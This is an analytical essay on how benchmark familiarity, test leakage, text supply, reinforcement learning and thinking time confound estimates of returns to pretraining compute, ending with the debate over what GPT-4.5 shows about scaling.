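Training data can also raise scores by making a model familiar with a type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025). Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same pretraining compute by 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

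Every model was then fine-tuned on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its size before fine-tuning on MMLU and about a fifth on GSM8K.

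Memorized questions probably don't explain the original lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the test measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They led by 11 or 12 points when the same questions were in multiple-choice format. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

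The practice material also changed how scores depended on compute. Before fine-tuning, older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about 10²² FLOP and then improved sharply. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and followed the logarithm of compute much more closely. Smaller models' lack of practice can therefore partly explain what looks like a sudden benefit of scale.

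These models and tests are old, but later work has found similar effects. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and variants that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The variants led the base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel then gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning, using one solved example and then the test questions without their answers. The lead almost vanished, although variants distilled from a strong teacher kept an advantage. This suggests that much of the ability was already there after pretraining. It doesn't show that the original gains were worthless, because the base model also needed extra training to catch up.

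Test questions can also leak into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, and their reference solutions, from memory. On 20 benchmarks, ERNIE had the highest average of four base models, at 85.2. Counting every leaked question as wrong reduced its average to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This penalty is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but even a much milder one would drop it from first place.

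Familiarity with a kind of task sometimes makes a model more useful, as when practice at mathematics helps people who need mathematics done. Almost nobody benefits from a model's practice at answering multiple-choice questions. In both cases, a forecaster shouldn't count the gain as a return to compute.

### Enough text for a thousandfold increase

Under Chinchilla's rule, a developer with a thousand times as much compute should train on about 32 times as much text. For a run with a thousand times GPT-4's compute, the number of tokens needed depends on how many the developer uses per parameter.

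| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the usual reading of Chinchilla | 13 trillion | 265 trillion |
| 39, as in Llama 3.1-405B | 9.5 trillion | 370 trillion |
| 600, the ratio Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4 | 2.4 trillion | 1,450 trillion |

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The stock is about enough for a training run at the Chinchilla ratio, but that would produce an enormous model that is expensive to use. Developers who prefer smaller models trained on more text would need almost five times the stock.

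Repeating text and adding synthetic text can stretch the supply to some extent. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fell quickly. One study covered by *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best mixtures of natural and rephrased text were about 30% rephrased, and that rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. That study and two similar ones left out the compute needed to generate the synthetic text, so their findings on how much to use assume that generating it takes no compute.

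The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what a shortage would cost. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.3, and limited model size and limited data contribute equally to the reducible loss. A thousandfold increase in compute then has these effects:

| Increase in text | Increase in parameters | Reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 32-fold | 65% |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 62% |
| None | 1,000-fold | 44% |

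A moderate shortage of new text makes little difference in this example, because a larger model makes up for most of the missing text. With no new text, even an infinitely large model could remove only half of the reducible loss. The calculation also assumes that the new text is as good as the old, although developers have presumably used much of the best text already.

The gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came when developers could still find much more text for each larger run and improve its quality. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training runs limited by compute from those limited by data. If a run a thousand times larger is limited by data, past generations are a poor guide to its results, because their text supply grew along with compute. Experiments that hold the supply of text fixed while compute grows would be a better guide.

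## Post-training and thinking time as rival explanations

After pretraining, a developer trains a model further with reinforcement learning, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and decides how long it may reason before it answers. All three affect the model's scores, and all three changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Released products are therefore poor evidence about the effect of pretraining compute.

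The changes are also hard to separate because they came close together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that within a few months developers began using much more reinforcement learning, had models write out long chains of reasoning, and spent more inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model). The speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index began at about the same time, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But progress didn't speed up on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. One would expect this if the acceleration came from post-training aimed at other kinds of task, but a single test isn't enough to show that it did.

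### Measuring post-training in units of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare methods that improve a model after pretraining. They calculated a compute multiplier for each, which they called the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score.
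2. Apply the method to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new, higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step requires a curve relating score to compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *m*. Then

multiplier = 10^(log(odds after ÷ odds before) ÷ log *m*)

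A method that raises a score from 50% to 70% raises the odds of a correct answer from 1 to 2.33. Let *m* be the factor by which ten times the compute multiplies those odds. If *m* is 1.6, roughly what the early-2025 trend on GPQA Diamond implies, the method is worth about 60 times the compute. If *m* is 2, as on MATH Level 5, the same improvement is worth only 17 times the compute. A large compute multiplier can mean that a method is very good or that extra compute does little to raise the score.

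Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and often could establish only a minimum for the multiplier. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests with a twentieth of the training compute, so its multiplier on those tests was above 20.

| Method | Multiplier | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
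|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose one | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Above 3,900 at following instructions; no gain on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

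For most of the methods in the survey, matching the gain through pretraining alone would take more than 5 times the compute, and for some it would take more than 20 times. Each figure comes from tests that the method was meant to help with, while extra pretraining tends to help with almost everything. We also can't multiply the figures to get the combined effect of several methods, because two methods may fix the same mistakes.

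### Early reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied this calculation to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

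Across several models and three tests of science and mathematics, estimates of the multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The true multiplier may be higher, because newer GPT models also had better pretraining methods, which makes the fitted curve too steep and lowers the estimate.

The multiplier also combines the effects of better training and longer thinking. To separate them, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". It assumed that the newer model was essentially the older one plus reasoning training. Training and thinking time contributed about equally, so a total multiplier of 10 would be roughly 3 from each, multiplied together. The split is imperfect because 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Turning it on made the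 answers another 10 to 20 times longer.

The gains varied by task. On about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than their counterparts. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location. Gains were largest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which provides a clear training signal.

More recent estimates often count reasoning training as part of general software progress. MIRI's weighted average of 60-fold a year includes it. One participant in an online discussion of MIRI's paper questioned whether this comparison is fair, because a model that thinks for longer may be replacing training compute with inference compute. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute but writes 30 times as much per answer, the developer has moved some of the compute from training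 to use.

### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute

Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 starts from the old 100-to-1 ratio of pretraining to post-training compute. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute raises total training compute by 2%, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples it. Once reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, post-training improved the model far more per unit of added compute.

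To illustrate, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same level. A developer who spent somewhat more on either stage would have a better model than GPT-4.5 while using much less compute.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning requires someone to design tasks and the model to attempt a huge number of them, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered. Epoch AI is inferring all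 this from outside the company, but its account fits the timing and prices of the models.

Pretraining compute may still have mattered. OpenAI's choice shows only that post-training gave a larger gain for the same added compute in 2025, and that advantage was bound to shrink. After a little more than four triplings, post-training would use as much compute as pretraining, and another tripling would double total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* similarly forecast that reasoning training could keep growing tenfold every few months only until it reached the limit of total training compute, perhaps within a year, and would then slow to about fourfold a year.

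On this reasoning, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used 2 to 15 times as much, so the prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI's return to larger training runs is some evidence that it still expected to gain from them, but we can't infer from it how much of Astra's improvement they produced.

There was little chance to observe the effect of pretraining compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, most leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Users saw rapid improvement for two and a half years while compute for the best models hardly grew. They also saw a few much larger models that weren't clearly better.

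### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may also give poor returns as developers scale it up. In the preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that the estimate rests mainly on two charts OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, against the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against thinking time. Each covers roughly a hundredfold range. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more thinking time, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning.

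A tenfold increase in thinking time multiplied the odds of a correct rather than a wrong answer by about four, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning doubled them. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which takes four doublings, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord found broadly the same pattern in o3's training curve and in the gaps between o1, o3 and GPT-5.

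Such increases were cheap at first because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase only doubles total training compute. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by 50. A thousandfold increase would be useful but extremely expensive. It would double the odds three times, raising a score from 50% to 89%.

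Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, so much of the cost recurs with every answer. Epoch AI largely agrees on this point and adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for a similar score, at a third of the cost.

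Epoch AI is more doubtful about the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, each chart has only a few points, and reinforcement learning methods have probably improved a lot since o1.

Some critics in the online discussion *How well does RL scale?* objected to treating gains from reinforcement learning as equivalent to some amount of inference compute. They argued that extra thinking stops helping at some point, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which that happens. In their view, GPT-4 with unlimited time would still fall short of GPT-5. If a model can't do a task however long it thinks, no amount of inference compute can replace better training.

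Another commenter suggested that the slope is shallow because a model's answers tend to get longer during reinforcement learning, so each training step takes more compute. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. Progress that depends on the logarithm of the number of steps would then have half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ord accepted that this could explain part of the result.

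Ord and the commenter disagreed about how reinforcement learning compares with pretraining. Ord's figures imply that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, while the commenter's guess implies a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. A rough comparison suggests that even the commenter's guess could be too pessimistic for mathematics, since a tenfold increase in training compute also roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer on MATH Level 5. This evidence is weak because the tests differ and reinforcement learning had targeted mathematics in particular. But Ord's comparison with pretraining is also indirect, and it is the least secure part of the argument.

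### Curves that level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the returns directly in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind, and fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where

- *R₀* is the success rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling that the rate approaches;
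- *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning;
- *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain;
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their best recipe, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's results closely followed the forecast, which shows that reinforcement learning can be predictable, at least over a doubling of compute.

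The experimental results differ greatly from Ord's straight line. In one set of runs, *B* was about 2, which means a model goes from a fifth of its possible gain to four-fifths with only 4 times more compute, rather than 10,000 times. At 10 times *C_mid*, it has made 99% of the gain, so further reinforcement learning with the same model, data and settings adds almost nothing. OpenAI's charts may reflect a long sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, which would spread the gains over a much wider range of compute.

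The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, far more than the 2-point variation between repeated runs. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings. Epoch AI also cites these experiments against Ord, because the best recipe's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, a common method. An estimate of how much reinforcement learning compute matches a given amount of compute used another way therefore applies only to a particular recipe.

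It is also hard to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they nearly doubled the compute, the run trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. If the right curve is uncertain after one doubling, extrapolating over several orders of magnitude deserves little confidence.

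### Whether larger base models gain more

So far, we have treated pretraining and post-training as if their effects could be added. Suppose instead that the gain in a model's score is

3*p* + 5*r* + *p* × *r*

where *p* and *r* are the increases in pretraining and reinforcement learning compute, in orders of magnitude. Without reinforcement learning, a thousandfold increase in pretraining adds 9 points. If both the small and the large model also get 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the large one leads by 21 points, because the last term adds another 12. Someone who compared only the base models would miss more than half of what the compute made possible. This possibility is one reason people disagree about whether GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without reasoning training, was a fair test of scale.

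The strongest evidence for such an interaction comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then taught selected models to reason in chess moves and trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, using the same methods for each. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during reinforcement learning, while model size had a weaker effect on the rate of improvement.

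Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They saved 14 versions of the model at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining and gave each the same post-training. The versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster.

Part of this effect may come from measuring gains in percentage points. If reinforcement learning raises a weak model from 10% to 20% and a strong one from 40% to 60%, the strong model gains twice as many points, but the odds of a correct answer rise 2.25-fold for both. Whether the effects interact therefore depends on how gains are measured. The researchers found that slopes shrink on easy puzzles, where strong models are close to the maximum score.

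Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for size in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning until it stopped helping. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from reinforcement learning.

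That addition raised pretraining compute by only a fifth, whereas quadrupling the model's size raised it fourfold. The kind of text a model has seen may therefore matter more than the amount of compute. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a related result on synthetic reasoning problems. With total compute held fixed, adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning raised scores on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone.

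The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Shen's team found that data had a larger effect than model size, and Bansal's team changed the size without changing the data. A developer who follows Chinchilla's rule increases both, and so would probably get some extra benefit from reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues also found that a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But the models also differed in architecture, so scale may not explain the whole difference.

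The value of a strong base model also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning greatly improved success on the first attempt but did little for the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts. Extra pretraining often improved that chance more. This suggests that reinforcement learning partly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach, in which case the base model limits what post-training can achieve. This isn't a general rule, though, because Cheng and colleagues found a planning task on which reinforcement learning raised success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

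An interaction as large as the one in the invented formula is therefore possible but unproven. All the controlled experiments used models far smaller than GPT-4, and nobody has shown that the extra benefit keeps growing over another three orders of magnitude.

### Comparisons that hold post-training fixed

To estimate the return to pretraining compute, researchers should give the same post-training to models with different amounts of pretraining, or compare base models, which have had no post-training. Comparisons between products rarely do either.

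| Comparison | What differs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Reinforcement learning and thinking time | Their combined effect |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking | Thinking time | The effect of thinking time |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | Size, data, post-training and thinking time | No single effect |
| Meta's Llama 3 models | Mainly size and compute | The return to training compute, roughly |
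| The chess models of Shen and colleagues | Size and amount of pretraining data | The return to pretraining at a given level of reinforcement learning |
| The two sizes of model from Bansal and colleagues | Size | The return to size with the same data |

Among released models, the Llama 3 family comes closest to a clean comparison. As tmychow points out, Meta released eight text-only versions over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its methods had little time to improve, although it may not have post-trained every size equally well.

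Giving models "the same post-training" can mean different things. Shen and colleagues compared models after equal reinforcement learning compute, which gives a large model fewer training steps because each step uses more compute. Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, which allows a large model to use more compute in total. Equal compute suits a developer with a fixed budget, while training to the limit is better for finding out how capable a base model can become.

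Thinking time is just as hard to hold fixed. Two models may write the same number of tokens, but one may reason much more concisely, as GPT-5.2's results on FrontierMath show. Testing each model at several token budgets would show whether one is better at every length or only when it can think for longer.

Outsiders can run such tests on released products, but they usually can't remove the post-training. A commenter on tmychow's essay argued that post-training had become more effective with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so it is very hard to isolate the effect of scale without access to the base models.

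## The dispute over GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 looked like the best chance since GPT-4 to see what more pretraining does. OpenAI trained it with far more compute than GPT-4 and without reasoning training, so fewer things changed at once than with GPT-5. Yet people who agree on most of the facts have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### The release

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), called it the company's largest model and a step forward in pretraining, and said that every new order of magnitude of compute would bring "novel capabilities". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that the model had matched the company's projections. According to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, OpenAI also said that the model's benchmark gains were similar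 to those from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

OpenAI was less confident elsewhere. Chief executive Sam Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". In the system card, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the company deleted that line within hours. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board.

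GPT-4.5 was poorly received. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI skeptic, called it "a nothing burger". Axios wrote in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns". tmychow notes that OpenAI announced a month and a half after the release that it would retire the model.

OpenAI published these scores at launch:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (a small reasoning model) |
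|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

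GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by 4 to 27 points. It scored far higher than o3-mini on factual knowledge but far lower on mathematics. Human testers preferred its answers over GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. The table omits the original GPT-4, the model that matters most for the dispute.

### How much compute it used

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The hardware evidence puts it at 6 to 27 times GPT-4's. Vladimir Nesov, whose hardware projections appeared earlier, assumes 100,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilization, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 14 times GPT-4's compute.

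The models' sizes suggest a lower figure. Outside experts cited by Kahn put GPT-4 at up to 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4.5 at up to 4 or 5 trillion, which is 2.2 to 2.8 times as many. If training text grew in the same proportion, in line with Chinchilla's rule, compute rose about 5- to 8-fold.

Most people in the dispute speak of a tenfold increase in compute, but it isn't clear what OpenAI meant by that. In the system card, OpenAI credited GPT-4.5 with "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", which is different from using more compute. Chen spoke of projecting the gains from an order of magnitude more computing power and better efficiency. If physical compute rose tenfold and efficiency rose fourfold a year for two years, effective compute rose 160-fold, which makes GPT-4.5's gains look much less impressive.

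### Ord's reading

Toby Ord, who made the scaling-paradox argument, thinks GPT-4.5 is evidence that the practical returns to pretraining have fallen. In an online discussion, Ord recalled that people were astonished when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, and that testers needed entirely new benchmarks to measure what it could do. Nothing similar happened with GPT-4.5, which in Ord's view climbed "about half of one benchmark" over GPT-4. Ord also pointed to leaks about disappointment inside OpenAI and how quickly the company shelved the model. In the essay *How well does RL scale?*, Ord wrote that pretraining scaling had stalled.

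Ord doesn't claim that the scaling laws for loss have failed. If a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes, its loss would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would become no more useful. Ord suspects that something similar is happening to real models, which have already trained on most books and gain little from more Reddit comments. This would reconcile Chen's account with the former employees', since GPT-4.5 could have met OpenAI's projections for loss and still have been a disappointing product. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 came out while OpenAI's pretraining losses were falling slowly.

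"Half of one benchmark" is a fair description of GPT-4.5's gain on GPQA. In Epoch AI's tests, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% and GPT-4.5 scored 38 points higher, a gain of about half the range between guessing and a perfect score. But GPT-3.5 had already scored 30.6% in Vals AI's tests, so the astonishing step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added only 2 or 3 points on GPQA, far fewer than the disappointing step to GPT-4.5. GPQA was too hard to show the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many of the tests that did show it were too easy to show much improvement after GPT-4. Ord acknowledges that this turnover in benchmarks makes the comparison difficult and the evidence subjective.

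### Nesov's reply

Nesov argued the opposite in a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, an essay urging people who think pretraining has stalled to expect advanced AI to take longer than they had forecast. Another participant in the online discussion later raised the comment with Ord.

Nesov agreed that GPT-4.5 used far more compute than the original GPT-4, and considered it very impressive next to that model. But users in 2025 were comparing it with newer models, some of which had plausibly trained on about 30,000 H100s, a system four times as powerful as GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much compute as those models. In Nesov's view, people observed that three times more compute is "not very impressive". Nesov expected training systems to grow another 120-fold to 250-fold by 2028–2030, and thought it unconvincing to judge the effect of such an increase from a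 threefold one.

Nesov also argues that many intermediate models now make it harder to see how large each jump is. Before ChatGPT, each scale had few well-known models, so each new one stood out. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. When improvements arrive in small steps, people may not notice how much they add up to.

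That explains why people weren't surprised, but not a small difference in scores, because anyone can still test the original GPT-4 against GPT-4.5. One critic replied that they would still have noticed a large jump between the two models, and they didn't. Impressions like these are hard to use as evidence either way.

### The arithmetic of the baseline

Suppose capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If a *k*-fold increase in compute brings a gain of *g*, a thousandfold increase brings

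g × 3 / log₁₀ k

If the observed gain g came from a tenfold increase in compute, the forecast for a thousandfold increase is 3g. If it came from a threefold increase, the forecast is 6.3g, because a thousandfold increase contains 6.3 threefold steps. The same observed gain therefore implies about twice as much progress if Nesov is right about the baseline. For the further 120-fold to 250-fold increase that Nesov projected, the forecasts are 2.1g to 2.4g with a tenfold step and 4.4g to 5.0g with a threefold step.

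On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 scored 7.3 points more than GPT-4o. If that gain came from a tenfold increase in compute, extrapolation predicts that a further thousandfold increase would add 22 points, for a score of 60%. If it came from a threefold increase, the predicted gain is 46 points, for a score of 84%. The lower forecast is slightly below what o3-mini, a far cheaper model, had already achieved through reasoning.

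The gain and the increase in compute must be measured between the same two models. Nesov in effect accuses the pessimists of measuring GPT-4.5's gain over recent models but its increase in compute over the original GPT-4. The table shows how much the increase in compute varies with the compute of the comparison model, assuming GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumed compute of the comparison model | Step to GPT-4.5 | Gain from a thousandfold increase | Forecast for SWE-bench Verified |
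|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o) | 30-fold | 2.0g | 53% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (same as GPT-4) | 14-fold | 2.6g | 57% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4o) | 6-fold | 3.9g | 66% |
| 8.4 × 10²⁵ (four times GPT-4, as Nesov suggests) | 3.6-fold | 5.4g | 78% |

Nesov's baseline is probably too high for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used between half and 2.4 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4o was also smaller than GPT-4, by a factor of 4 to 8 in tmychow's estimate. A model that uses a quarter as many parameters per token as GPT-4 would need 16 times as much text to reach four times the compute. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, so GPT-4o would have needed about 200 trillion, or many passes over a smaller dataset. The baseline is more plausible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that many users preferred to GPT-4.5. Epoch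 AI's range for it extends to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov's more general point holds whatever the baseline. The choice of questions alone gives the 7.3-point gain a standard error of about 3 points, and extrapolating from a threefold step multiplies that error by 6.3, along with the gain. But this uncertainty doesn't justify optimism, because if a threefold step is weak evidence about whether scaling has stalled, it is equally weak evidence that a further 120-fold increase would be worth having.

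### Whether the original GPT-4 is a fair baseline

Comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 covers a larger increase in compute, but also two years of improvements in data and post-training. One participant in the discussion with Ord argued that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, and took this as solid evidence that pretraining was still producing gains as large as before. They gave no source for GPT-4's score, which would be about 4% if the claim is right.

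GPT-4o had already reached 30.7%, probably with not much more compute than GPT-4. On these figures, about four-fifths of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had been made by GPT-4o, presumably mostly through better methods. Post-training also affects the score, since OpenAI reported 35% for GPT-4.5 before safety training and 38% after it. A very low score can also easily rise tenfold, but GPT-4.5's 38% cannot, because the maximum is 100%.

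On GPQA, the 38-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is split more evenly. GPT-4o had gained 21 points, and GPT-4.5 added 18 (the figures are rounded). If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, it is a useful control, because comparing it with GPT-4.5 removes the effect of many improvements in methods that both models share. The 18 points came from a 6-fold to 30-fold increase in compute, or 12 to 23 points per tenfold increase, compared with 12 in Epoch AI's trend in early 2025. So on this test GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend even when GPT-4o is the baseline, provided that Nesov's compute estimate is about right.

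tmychow reached a similar result by fitting a trend to Meta's eight Llama 3 models and extrapolating to GPT-4.5. The model's scores were on or above the trend. One version of the calculation assumed ten times GPT-4's physical compute and fourfold yearly gains in efficiency, or 160 times the effective compute. Only one of those 2.2 orders of magnitude is physical compute, so the result is compatible with compute having produced less than half of the gain over GPT-4.

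GPT-4o isn't a perfect control either. OpenAI had been refining it for months, while Nesov suspects that GPT-4.5 was released with little refinement. GPT-4.5's training data ended in October 2023, and The Decoder suggests that the model missed later advances in synthetic data. These differences would make GPT-4.5 look worse than its compute warranted. But OpenAI also described new architecture, optimization and post-training methods in GPT-4.5, which would make the extra compute look more valuable than it was.

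### What OpenAI's choices reveal

Ord's other argument is based on what OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. If the company gave the model the same post-training that had improved GPT-4, then ten times the compute added little. If it didn't, Ord sees no reason why OpenAI would neglect its most expensive system unless it thought the model wasn't very good. Ord also asks why OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, when it had turned smaller models into reasoning models that beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and coding. If a reasoning version would have been too slow or expensive, Ord argues, that is a serious flaw in scaling up.

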